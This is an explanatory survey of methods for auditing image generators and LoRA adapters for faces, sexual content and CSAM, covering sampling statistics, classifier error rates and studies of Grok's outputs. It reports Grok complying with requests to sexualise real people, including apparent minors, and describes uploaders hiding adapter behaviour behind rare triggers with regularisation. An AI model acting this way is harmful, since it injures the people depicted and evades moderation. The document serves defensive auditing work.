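# Auditing generative image models for unwanted concepts through parameters or generated outputs

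## What it means to ask whether an image model can produce a concept

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Several of these models, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are open-weight, so anyone can download their learned numbers (the weights) and retrain them on a handful of pictures. An auditor checks whether such a model can produce a given kind of content, such as a living person's face, a film studio's character, adult sexual content or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Researchers call whatever the auditor is looking for a "concept", whether it is one face or a whole category. The auditor can generate images and have software or people judge them, or examine the model's internal numbers without generating anything. For CSAM, the second method may be the only lawful one.

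Suppose someone uploads a 25 MB file to a hosting site, leaving the description, tags and sample images blank, and the site has to decide whether to publish it. The file is a LoRA adapter, a small set of weight changes that a user adds to a full model (the base model) to teach it a subject, style or kind of content. The size is ordinary for an adapter. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives 25 MB for one adapter to Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with about 5 GB for the model itself.

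Thin descriptions are also common. Yuan and colleagues collected the public records of 100,200 adapters on Civitai, a popular sharing site, and most listed no trigger word, the prompt word that activates what the adapter learned. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 adapters on a large platform and found that the completeness of the record depended mostly on which training program the uploader had used. About 21% had a detailed training log, while another 45% had little more than the base model, a step count and one trigger word. Uploaders control all of this information and can falsify it, so the moderator needs evidence from the file itself.

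### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion and FLUX are diffusion models. They learn to remove noise from spoiled pictures, and they make new pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it bit by bit. The classic recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image x₀, a step number t between 1 and 1,000, and a set of random numbers ε, one for each number in the image. The noised image is

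xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. On the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the image at step 500 has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise a weight of about 0.96. At step 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006, and nothing recognisable is left.

The network receives xₜ and t and has to predict ε. If ε̂ is its prediction, training adjusts the weights to shrink

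‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

averaged over many images, steps and draws of noise. This gap is the denoising error. Anyone who has the weights can compute it for any existing picture, and the result is a number, with no new image.

To generate an image, the software starts with pure random noise at step 1,000 and counts down. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the image, and the software subtracts a fraction of that prediction and adds a little fresh noise, except at the last step. The same prompt gives a different picture for each random start, so any set of outputs is a sample of what the model can produce.

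Running diffusion directly on pixels takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) instead runs it on latents, which are smaller grids of numbers. An encoder, trained beforehand, compresses an image into a latent, and a decoder expands a latent back into an image. In SDXL, the larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), a latent of 128 by 128 represents a picture of roughly 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Because the picture exists only after the decoder has run, an auditor can run the diffusion network, record the intermediate values it computes (its activations), and stop before producing a picture.

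The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 each vector has 768 of them. Cross-attention layers then connect the words to places in the picture. Each location in the latent produces a query vector Q, each token produces a key K and a value V, and the layer computes

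softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The product QKᵀ scores how well each location matches each token. The softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and each location receives the tokens' values mixed in those proportions. With the prompt "a red fox on snow", the locations where the fox is forming might draw mostly on "red" and "fox". Two learned matrices produce K and V from the text, so a change to either matrix changes what a word does to the picture.

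The software also exaggerates the prompt's influence. It predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then multiplies the difference between the two predictions by a number the user can set. Yuan and colleagues note that a higher number makes images match the prompt more closely and reduces their variety. A model's output therefore depends on its settings as well as on its weights and the prompt.

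Newer models differ from this account in ways that affect auditing. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most leading systems now use transformers instead of the U-Net, the convolutional network in older Stable Diffusion models, and are trained by a method called flow matching. In the version described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the noised image lies on a straight line between picture and noise, zₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, with t running from 0 to 1. The network predicts the direction of that line, ε − x₀. Since ε = zₜ + (1 − t)(ε − x₀), a prediction of the direction also gives a prediction of the noise, so the denoising error is still defined.

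Cross-attention carries over less well. Esser and colleagues combine text tokens and image patches into one sequence and apply a single attention operation to both. FLUX.1 does the same in a transformer. *NanoFLUX* (2026), a paper on compressing the model for phones, reports that this transformer has about 12 billion weights. An auditor cannot simply reuse a test written for a U-Net's cross-attention layers on such a model. This is a practical problem because the models used in research no longer match those used in practice. FLUX was the base for 68.7% of the adapters whose base Africa and colleagues could identify, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 4.0%. Yet their main benchmark uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, and so do all the adapters that Yuan and colleagues trained for their controlled tests.

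### What a LoRA adapter changes

Retraining a model in full changes every weight and produces a new file as large as the old one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way for language models, and users of image models took it up. They froze each original matrix W and learned a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 weights. B has 768 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 768 columns, where r is the rank of the adapter. At rank 16, B and A have 12,288 weights each and 24,576 together, about 4% as many as W. Rank 16 is the most common rank, used in 47.4% of the adapters whose rank Africa and colleagues could read.

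The saving also limits a rank-16 correction to changing the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions, whatever the input. This helps auditors because training has to use those few directions for what the training images have in common, and the strongest of them (the leading singular vectors of BA) may reveal the subject. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model and every later difference comes from training.

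Adapters vary in which matrices they change. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, 64.2% of adapters changed both attention layers and feed-forward or projection layers, 13.1% changed only attention layers, and 20.5% changed only feed-forward or projection layers. An audit that inspects only attention layers would probably miss the last group.

Because the correction BA is added to W, a user can scale it up or down, add several adapters to one base model, or fold BA into W and share the result as an ordinary full model. An adapter can't generate images on its own, so the auditor also needs the base model. This is rarely an obstacle, since everyone who uses the adapter needs the base model too.

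### Three questions about one file

The moderator with the 25 MB file could be asking any of three things.

A moderator may need to know whether a model can draw a named concept, for example because a studio has complained about a character or a singer about her likeness. The moderator already has the name and probably some pictures. Yuan and colleagues call this check concept auditing. They found no agreed definition of a concept, since "Disney characters" and "Mickey Mouse" are both reasonable candidates, so they define a concept by example. It counts as present if the model can generate recognisable images that match a small set of reference pictures. This definition is workable, but the choice of pictures can still leave the concept vague. Ten stills of an actor in the same costume may define the costume as much as the actor.

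An auditor may want to know whether an adapter belongs to a harmful category, without having a particular person or character in mind. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a classification problem, using adapters with known labels to learn a rule that predicts whether a new adapter was trained on material from the category. The category's boundary depends on policy. For example, a platform might allow some adult content but none involving minors. Labelled adapters can also be hard to obtain. Suriyakumar and colleagues had to go through authorised bodies to test on any CSAM adapters. Africa and colleagues used a proxy, training their detector on harmless adapters that differ in the apparent age of the faces they depict.

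*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a moderator wants to know what an uploader trained an adapter on but has no particular concept in mind. Qiu, Fang and colleagues look for a prompt that brings out the main concept the adapter learned. Checking a list of names would miss any concept not on the list. Cataloguing every difference between the adapted model and the base model would not be enough either, because training on one subject also changes how the model draws others. For example, an adapter trained on press photographs of one politician might also change how the model draws suits, microphones and flags, and the catalogue would not show which change the uploader wanted.

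When someone uploads a file without a description, the category question should probably come first. An auditor can ask it without a lead and use the answer to decide whether to publish the file or hold it for review. The named-concept test suits a complaint from a rights holder, while an investigator who has to explain what a suspicious file is for needs to identify the undisclosed concept.

### Capability, tendency and specialisation

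"Can it produce this?" can also be a question about tendency, capability or specialisation. Tendency is what a model does under ordinary prompts. Capability is what someone can make it do with some prompt, setting or combination with other files. Specialisation is narrower than capability, and means that someone trained the adapter directly on the content in question.

Someone might train an adapter on twenty photographs of a private individual, with the nonsense word "ohwx" in every caption. (Yuan and colleagues found "ohwx" among the trigger words on Civitai.) A user who types "a woman in a café" may get a stranger, and judged by ordinary prompts, the model has no tendency to depict the woman in the photographs. When the prompt includes the trigger word, her face appears. The model is capable of depicting her, and the adapter is specialised in doing so.

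The twenty photographs contained no adult sexual content, so the adapter is not specialised in it, and ordinary prompts may well produce none. But a user who also loads an adapter trained on pornography may get sexual images of the same woman, a capability that belongs to the combination of adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that capability is not an intrinsic property of an adapter in isolation, and they restrict their claims to direct specialisation, leaving out merged models and combined adapters.

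An adapter can also be specialised in a concept without being able to produce it. The definition that Suriyakumar and colleagues use concerns only the training data, so an adapter whose training went badly still counts as specialised, even though it may draw nothing recognisable. And if the base model can already draw Mickey Mouse, it will usually still be able to draw him with almost any adapter loaded, whatever the uploader trained the adapter on.

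These distinctions determine what a piece of evidence can show. One recognisable image proves that a model can produce a concept, but failed prompts, however many, don't rule it out, because another prompt might have worked. Suriyakumar and colleagues raise this objection to output-based testing, which records what a model generates under the prompts that testers chose. Whether an adapter was specialised for a concept depends on how it was trained, so that question has a definite answer even when no one knows the right prompt. Checking for specialisation supports a narrower conclusion, because an adapter that passes may still supply one of two concepts that are harmful in combination.

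It is not always clear from a paper's wording which of these it measures. Yuan and colleagues ask whether a model "can" generate a concept, but they test this by comparing the adapted model's denoising error with that of its base model. If the base model already draws the concept and the adapter leaves it alone, there should be little difference between the two errors. Their test is therefore closer to a test of specialisation than their question implies.

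One way uploaders can deliberately make an adapter look harmless under ordinary prompts is to pair a rare trigger word with regularisation, extra training that preserves the model's normal behaviour when the trigger is absent. Among 13,224 adapters with detailed training logs, Africa and colleagues found a rare trigger word in 12.4%, which is unremarkable because hobbyists use such words to teach a model a new subject. Only 22 adapters, or 0.2%, combined a rare trigger with regularisation. The practice looks uncommon, but the count covers only uploaders who left their logs in the file, and anyone concealing an adapter's behaviour has a reason to remove them.

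### What the auditor has to work with

The choice of audit depends on what the auditor holds.

| The auditor has | What this permits |
|---|---|
| A prompt interface only | Sending prompts and judging the images that come back |
| The weights of the adapter and its base model | The same with safety filters switched off; recording activations; reading the weights; searching for an undisclosed concept |
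| The weights and a set of labelled adapters | Training a detector for a harmful category on activations or weights |
| The weights and reference images of the concept | Measuring the denoising error on those images to test for a named concept |

An outsider who studies a commercial model through its website falls in the top row. Podell and colleagues complained in 2023 that such closed models are hard to assess impartially for bias and limitations. The newer non-generative methods don't help, because they all need the weights. Reference images help somewhat, because the auditor can compare the outputs with them, but the evidence still consists of outputs.

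A hosting site is better placed to audit a model because the uploader hands over the weights. Access to the weights also makes ordinary image generation a fairer test, because the site can turn off any safety filter that would otherwise affect the results. The filters that come with many models are optional add-ons, as Yuan and colleagues point out, and users can disable them after downloading the model.

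A site may have all of a model's weights but no reference images of the concept it is checking for. Qiu and colleagues assume a moderator who has the adapter and the base model, but no trigger words, reference images or training data. Yuan and colleagues assume a little more, and their test of adapters from Civitai uses ten pictures of the concept for each adapter. Ten pictures are easy to find for a film star and harder for a private person. As Suriyakumar and colleagues object, a method that needs such pictures cannot be used for CSAM, because the auditor could not lawfully hold them.

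### How to read a detector's score

Most automatic audits score each model and flag those that score above a threshold. The invented counts in this table describe a detector that has examined 1,000 adapters, 100 of which are harmful.

| Invented counts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful adapters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless adapters | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

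Recall, the share of harmful adapters that the detector flags, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless adapters that it flags, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision, the share of flagged adapters that are harmful, is 90 out of 135, or about 67%. So a third of the flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 5%, and precision would be lower still if fewer than one in ten adapters were harmful.

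None of these figures is enough on its own. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can also mislead. It is 94.5% here, but a detector that never raised a flag would score 90%. The problem is smaller when a test uses equal numbers of positive and negative cases, as Yuan and colleagues do with their adapters from Civitai, because a detector that always gives the same answer then scores only 50%.

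All these figures change with the threshold, so researchers often report the AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. In another invented example, three harmful adapters score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful adapter scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

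The AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but a site cannot use it alone to work out how many false flags to expect at the threshold it picks. The AUROC also doesn't show how few cases it may be based on. Suriyakumar and colleagues could test on only 18 CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so each missed adapter would lower the recall by almost six percentage points.

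## Generating images and classifying them

The most direct way to check an image model for a concept is to generate images and look for it. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and generates images from each using different seeds, the numbers that set the random starting noise. The auditor then works out what share of the images show the concept, usually by using a classifier, a program that labels images. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, so the same audit works on a downloaded adapter and on a commercial website.

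### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a moderator suspects that an unlabelled adapter depicts a certain singer. The moderator generates 300 images, each from a different prompt, and she appears in none of them. She might still appear in the next one. If a share p of all images from such prompts show her, the chance that n independent images all miss her is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

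p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n sampled images are clean, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unwanted images is the rate above which a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. This bound is close to 3/n once n is above 30 or so, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is 0.99% for 300 clean images and 0.1% for 3,000. To bring it down to one in 10,000, the moderator would need about 30,000 clean images from a single adapter.

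The formula assumes that the images are independent. Auditors often generate many images from each prompt, which is easier than writing new prompts, but those images tend to resemble one another. In the extreme case, each prompt produces the singer either every time or never. Then 300 images from three prompts provide only as much information as three images, and the upper bound is 63%.

The bound also holds only for the kind of prompts the auditor used. If the uploader tied the singer's face to the word "ohwx" and none of the 300 prompts contained it, the bound can be correct and still not apply to what a user gets by typing "ohwx".

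The share of generated images flagged as unsafe can depend heavily on the prompts. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) trained the same text-to-image model on seven sets of images that differed in size and in the share of unsafe images, which covered nudity, violence, self-harm and several other categories. Each trained model then generated 1,000 images from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out unsafe content. A classifier flagged between 0.5% and 1.5% of the images from safe prompts, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to classifier noise, and between 18% and 29% of those from adversarial prompts.

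A single overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of safe and adversarial prompts. The model whose training set contained no flagged images scored 1.2% on safe prompts and 18.3% on adversarial ones, or 16.6% overall. With equal numbers of each, it would have scored about 10%. A rate quoted without its prompts means very little, but comparing two models on the same set of prompts keeps the mix constant.

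An unsafe output is also poor evidence of unsafe training data. Friedrich and colleagues first suspected that the 16.6% rate came from unsafe pictures their filter had missed, so they retrained the model without any picture that any of four classifiers had flagged. The rate fell only to 13.6%, and they concluded that the model can compose unsafe scenes from pictures that are each safe on their own. Further training the 16.6% model on a few thousand attractive photographs, none of them unsafe, raised its rate to 25.3%, possibly because the model had become better at drawing in general. These were whole models trained from scratch, and an adapter might behave differently.

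### Guessing the prompt

When an adapter's record gives no trigger word, an auditor who has reference pictures of the concept can look for other prompts in a few ways. The simplest is to caption the pictures with software and use the captions as prompts. An adversarial search uses software to alter a prompt step by step, keeping the changes that bring the output closer to the target. Prompt recovery infers a string of words that fits the pictures.

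Yuan and colleagues compared all three on adapters they had trained themselves, so they knew the right answers. The adapters were for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and covered 50 celebrities, with about 20 pictures each, and 10 cartoon characters, with an average of 417 pictures each. They trained on half of each set and kept the other half for the audit. They used an off-the-shelf captioning model for captions, UnlearnDiff for adversarial search, and PEZ for prompt recovery.

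They paired each of the three sources of prompts with two ways of judging the images, which gave six baselines. One way used a classifier they had trained on the collected pictures of the celebrities and characters. The other used CLIP, a general model that places images and text in the same vector space, so that software can pick the name closest to an image. The baselines scored as follows on the celebrity adapters.

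| Source of prompts | Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Seconds per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | Trained classifier | 100% | 6% | 53% | 75 |
| Captions | CLIP | 64% | 32% | 57% | 76 |
| Adversarial search | Trained classifier | 55% | 92% | 58% | 2,010 |
| Adversarial search | CLIP | 51% | 98% | 51% | 1,560 |
| Prompt recovery (PEZ) | Trained classifier | 75% | 76% | 75% | 1,162 |
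| Prompt recovery (PEZ) | CLIP | 56% | 80% | 59% | 933 |

Generating images from captions and checking them with the trained classifier raised no false alarms but missed 94% of the celebrities. This may be because a caption such as "a woman in a black dress" rarely produces the particular woman the adapter learned. The classifier may also have failed to recognise faces that did appear, and the table doesn't show which happened.

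Adversarial search, by contrast, caught 92% of the celebrities but also raised a false alarm on about three quarters of the negatives, as implied by its precision of 55% on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. This may be partly because a search gives the classifier many chances to be wrong. If a classifier mistakes 2% of images for the target, and the search stops at the first match, then 50 independent attempts will produce a false match 64% of the time. The way the test counts errors may also contribute. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can draw some celebrities without any adapter, so a thorough search could find a face that the base model already knew how to draw, and the test would still count it as a mistake because the adapter had not learned that face.

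PEZ with the trained classifier was the most accurate of the six, at 75%, but it took 1,162 seconds per concept. At that rate, checking one adapter against a list of 1,000 names would take more than 13 days on the same hardware. Captioning took 75 seconds per concept, so the same list would still take about 21 hours.

Captions did much better on the cartoon characters. With the trained classifier, they reached 79% accuracy and 66% recall, slightly ahead of PEZ at 77%. Cartoon characters are perhaps easier to describe in words, and the trained classifier was also better at recognising them. CLIP did badly here too. Combined with adversarial search, it scored 44%, which is worse than guessing.

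Yuan and colleagues then repeated the test with adapters whose trigger words were unrelated to the concept, as a simple imitation of a hidden trigger. The recall of captions with the trained classifier on celebrities rose from 6% to 60%, although one would expect captions to fail completely in this case. They suggest that adapters memorise a concept more strongly when its trigger is odd. If so, the adapters also produce the concept for prompts that don't contain the trigger, and an unknown trigger word is less of an obstacle than it seems. However, an uploader who wanted to hide a concept could try to prevent this, and the test did not cover such attempts.

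The baselines' scores call for some caution. Yuan and colleagues compared them with their own method, which uses denoising error and reached 92% accuracy on the same celebrities, and people seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. UnlearnDiff is also meant for a different task, finding any prompt that brings back a concept someone has tried to erase from a model. False alarms on unrelated concepts hardly come up in that task. The speed comparison will probably hold up better, since any search has to run the model many times.

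### Classifiers and generated images

Even when a prompt produces the unwanted concept, a person or a classifier has to recognise it in the image. Many classifiers were trained on photographs, and generated images differ from photographs in texture, lighting and the kinds of mistakes they contain. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier that was right on 89.2% of celebrity pictures and 98.1% of cartoon pictures from their collections, but they report that such detectors become much less reliable on generated images.

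If a classifier catches only a share r of the images that show the concept (its recall), the auditor has to divide the statistical bound by r. With 300 unflagged images, a recall of 90% raises the upper bound from 0.99% to 1.1%, which hardly matters, but a recall of 44% raises it to 2.3%. The auditor therefore needs to know the classifier's recall on generated images of the relevant kind. Recent measurements suggest that this recall varies greatly.

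*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety classifiers with human judgement on 400 generated images. Two people labelled each image safe or unsafe and discussed their disagreements. The Safety Checker that comes with Stable Diffusion matched their labels on 59.0% of the images, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5%, and Moderation API, a commercial moderation service, on 89.2%. These figures can't be used in the bound because they don't separate missed unsafe images from false alarms. Still, the Safety Checker is a weak basis for an audit because it disagreed with people on about four images in ten.

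Results also depend on the classifier. Friedrich and colleagues ran four classifiers on images from a single model and got unsafe rates from 9.2% to 19.3%. The classifiers follow different policies about what is unsafe, so this gap need not mean that any of them is malfunctioning. All four gave the same ranking of models trained on different shares of unsafe images. An automatic audit therefore seems more reliable for comparing two models than for measuring how unsafe either one is.

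The same study offers some evidence that generated images are harder to judge. Friedrich and colleagues ran the four classifiers over about 1.5 million real photographs and 7.9 million generated images. All four passed 94% of the photographs, but only about 84% of the generated images. Most of the difference comes from one classifier, LlamaGuard-3, which flagged 12.8% of the generated images and 3.4% of the photographs. The two collections also differ in content, so the comparison is only suggestive. Stronger evidence comes from a side experiment in which they trained one model for too long on a small set of pictures. Its images broke down into visual artefacts, and the classifier flagged those as unsafe.

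A classifier's recall can fall sharply on kinds of harm its makers did not have in mind. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied images that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records, fake login pages and diagrams of dangerous procedures. It tested five dedicated safety classifiers on 500 generated images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of the same types. The classifiers caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful images when given the image alone. Llama Guard 4's recall rose from 14.6% to 43% when it also received the prompt. Auditors always have the prompts, so they can supply them without collecting more data.

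Large general-purpose models did better. With a general safety policy as its instructions, GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% of the harmful images. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the policy with a list of specific conditions to check for each type of harm, it caught 90.8% and flagged none of the 200 harmless images. By the same formula as before, though, zero false positives in 200 images are consistent with a false positive rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, if only 1% of a model's images were harmful, about six in ten flags would be wrong.

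Text inside images causes similar problems for classifiers. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues used four image models to generate pictures containing offensive words. A classifier built for unsafe scenes caught 6% to 16% of them, depending on the image model, and the Stable Diffusion filter caught 27% to 46%. Software that read the text and checked it for toxicity caught 50% to 91%. Misspellings, which image models often produce, caused it to miss insults that a person could still read.

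These tests cover broad categories, but for a named person or character, the auditor needs a classifier that recognizes that face. The auditor will often have to build it from the same few reference pictures used for the prompts.

### Taking an inventory of the images

The audits described so far look for something the auditor has already named. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, developed a method called Concept2Concept that lists whatever appears. The auditor draws N prompts from a chosen collection and generates K images from each. An object detector then labels everything it recognises in each picture and marks where it is. The frequency of a concept c is simply

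P(c) = (number of images that contain c) / (N × K)

and the same count for pairs of concepts shows which ones tend to appear together. A further measure shows how much a concept's frequency varies from prompt to prompt. A concept that turns up whatever the prompt has a low score, and one that depends on particular words has a high score.

In a small demonstration, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts of the form "A photo of a young person jogging", varying the age and the action. Women appeared in about 60% of pictures of jogging, and men in about 80% of pictures of running. When the prompt described a person with a disability, nearly every image contained a wheelchair. Counting what appeared in the images revealed this association without anyone having to suspect it beforehand.

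The method has revealed serious problems in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset that researchers have used to train and score image models. It contains prompts and generated images, and records which of two images users preferred. Abdel Magid and colleagues drew ten random samples of 1,000 entries and kept the preferred images. In these, the label "girl" often appeared together with labels for nudity and underwear. Tracing the labels back to the images and prompts, they found pornography and CSAM, although the prompts they examined had not called for it. The dataset's makers had filtered it with a list of forbidden keywords, which could not catch harmful images generated from innocent prompts. The makers took the dataset offline after the findings were reported to them.

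Another case involved StableImageNet, an imitation of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled pictures for training image classifiers. Its maker generated the images by putting each ImageNet category into a fixed prompt. The images for "turnstile" showed a band called Turnstile instead of a type of gate, and those for "redbone" showed people instead of a breed of hound.

An inventory like this depends on the detector's vocabulary. A detector would probably label a private individual's face "woman", missing that the adapter depicts a specific person, which is what a moderator needs to know. Results can also vary between tools. When Abdel Magid and colleagues repeated two earlier studies of how image models depict professions, they found women in 28.4% of images where one study had found 31.1%, but in only 19.6% where the other had found 31.6%. The inventory also covers only images generated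 from a given set of prompts, so it misses a concept hidden behind an unknown trigger word. It is best suited to auditing datasets or a model's ordinary behaviour, where the auditor knows the prompts but not what the images will contain.

### Closed models

An outsider auditing a closed model can examine only its outputs. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran Concept2Concept on ChatGPT's image generator as well as on open models, because the method doesn't require the weights. However, such an audit tests the whole service, including any filter that blocks prompts or withholds images. If no harmful images come back, the auditor cannot easily tell whether the model is unable to produce them or a filter stopped them.

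Auditors can send a generator prompts written to elicit the unwanted concept. Zhu and colleagues sent 669 requests for harmful documents, diagrams and similar images to 11 image generators, most of them commercial. On average the generators refused 2.45% of the requests, and the most cautious, GPT Image 2, refused 5.38%. Three AI models then scored how usable the resulting images were for their harmful purpose, and their scores closely tracked those of human raters on a sample of 300. The study shows that these generators will produce such images on request, but it doesn't measure how often people request them.

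To find that out, an auditor needs a sample of what real users generate. Most services keep these outputs private, but xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies publicly to users on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began telling it to undress or sexualise people in photographs, and several groups collected the results.

Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering by content. Google's Gemini model labelled 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 2% as showing people who looked 18 or younger. A check of 100 images by hand gave the same fractions for attire, but its margin of error is about ten percentage points, so it rules out only large errors. Bouchaud also looked through the images of young people and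 identified 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images of likely children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts come to about 3 million and 23,000.

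If the sample was random, the margin of error on the 65% is about 0.7 percentage points. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, so chance alone could put it anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate would also be much more sensitive to false alarms, since a classifier that wrongly flagged one image in 1,000 would produce about 20 of the 101. Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* reports that CCDH manually reviewed images of people who appeared to be under 18 to confirm them, which reduces this risk.

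The 65% depends far more on the definition than on the sampling. As quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and sexual fluids. It did not look at the prompts, so a user who asked for an imaginary woman on a beach counts the same as a user who had Grok undress a photo of a classmate. The 3 million therefore does not estimate how many real people's photographs Grok sexualised without consent.

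The *New York Times* made a separate, narrower estimate that counted only sexualised images of women. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used one AI model to find images containing women and another to decide whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. From 525,000 images, they estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or at least 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

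*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) later looked for sexualised images of real people made without their consent, and its figure was about a twentieth of CCDH's. The researchers used ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026, collecting about 20 of the latest conversations each time. This gave them an approximately random sample of 2 million conversations, of which 50,041 had a generated image they could still retrieve. An open model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041.

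| Audit | Images posted | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | A person in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexual poses, revealing clothing or sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | A user explicitly requested an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied | 3.05% |

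The drop from 65% to 3% reflects both the stricter definition and a change in the product. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January and barred requests for real people in revealing clothing the following week. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Meanwhile, Grok Imagine, a separate xAI product, was still producing far more explicit material. A rate measured on a closed system applies only to one product in one period, and the company can change that rate overnight without changing the model's weights.

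The study by Fontana and colleagues also shows why a sensitive classifier needs checking. Qwen3.5 missed very little in a validation sample. If the human reviewer's decisions were correct, it wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of the harmless conversations. But harmless conversations were so much more common than harmful ones that 42% of its flags were wrong. Without the manual review, the study's estimate would have been 5.3%.

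Other errors are harder to correct. The researchers could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, and X or the users may have deleted some of those images because they were abusive. If all the missing images were abusive, the share would be 5.8%. The cases were also not independent. Nine users accounted for about a fifth of the confirmed cases, so a few people joining or leaving could shift the rate noticeably. The usual margin of error would be too narrow because it treats every image as a separate draw.

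Studies like these depend on the company leaving its outputs public and tolerating their collection. Fontana and colleagues spread their requests over ten accounts because X would have been more likely to block a single account. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into non-consensual sexual images on the platform. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but Conger and colleagues reported in January 2026 that an appeal was pending.

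## Human reviewers, and images that may not lawfully be generated

Most output-based audits end with a person reviewing images. In the Grok study by Fontana and colleagues, for example, a human reviewer checked what the software had flagged. This is manageable when the concept is a singer's face or a cartoon character, but auditing for CSAM requires the reviewer to look at images of child sexual abuse, which almost nobody may lawfully generate.

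### What a person can judge

Whether an image is harmful often depends on facts that the image doesn't show. The same picture of a woman in a bikini could be a swimwear advertisement or an attack on a classmate. Fontana and colleagues counted an image only if a user had explicitly requested an intimate picture of a real person, so someone had to read the conversation as well as look at the image.

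People judge a likeness better when they know the face. A moderator with ten reference pictures of a woman who isn't a public figure is comparing two strangers' faces, much as a classifier does, and may not do it any better. The woman herself or one of her friends would be a better judge, and if she made the complaint, the site can ask her.

Apparent age is harder to judge because a generated person has no true age. Investigators can sometimes establish the age of a real person in a photograph, but a reviewer of a generated image can only judge how old the figure looks, and two careful people may differ over whether it looks 16 or 19. Offenders also use generative models to alter parts of existing abuse images, as Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety non-profit Thorn. It then becomes hard to tell whether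 an image shows a child who is being abused now, a victim whom police have already found, or a deepfake.

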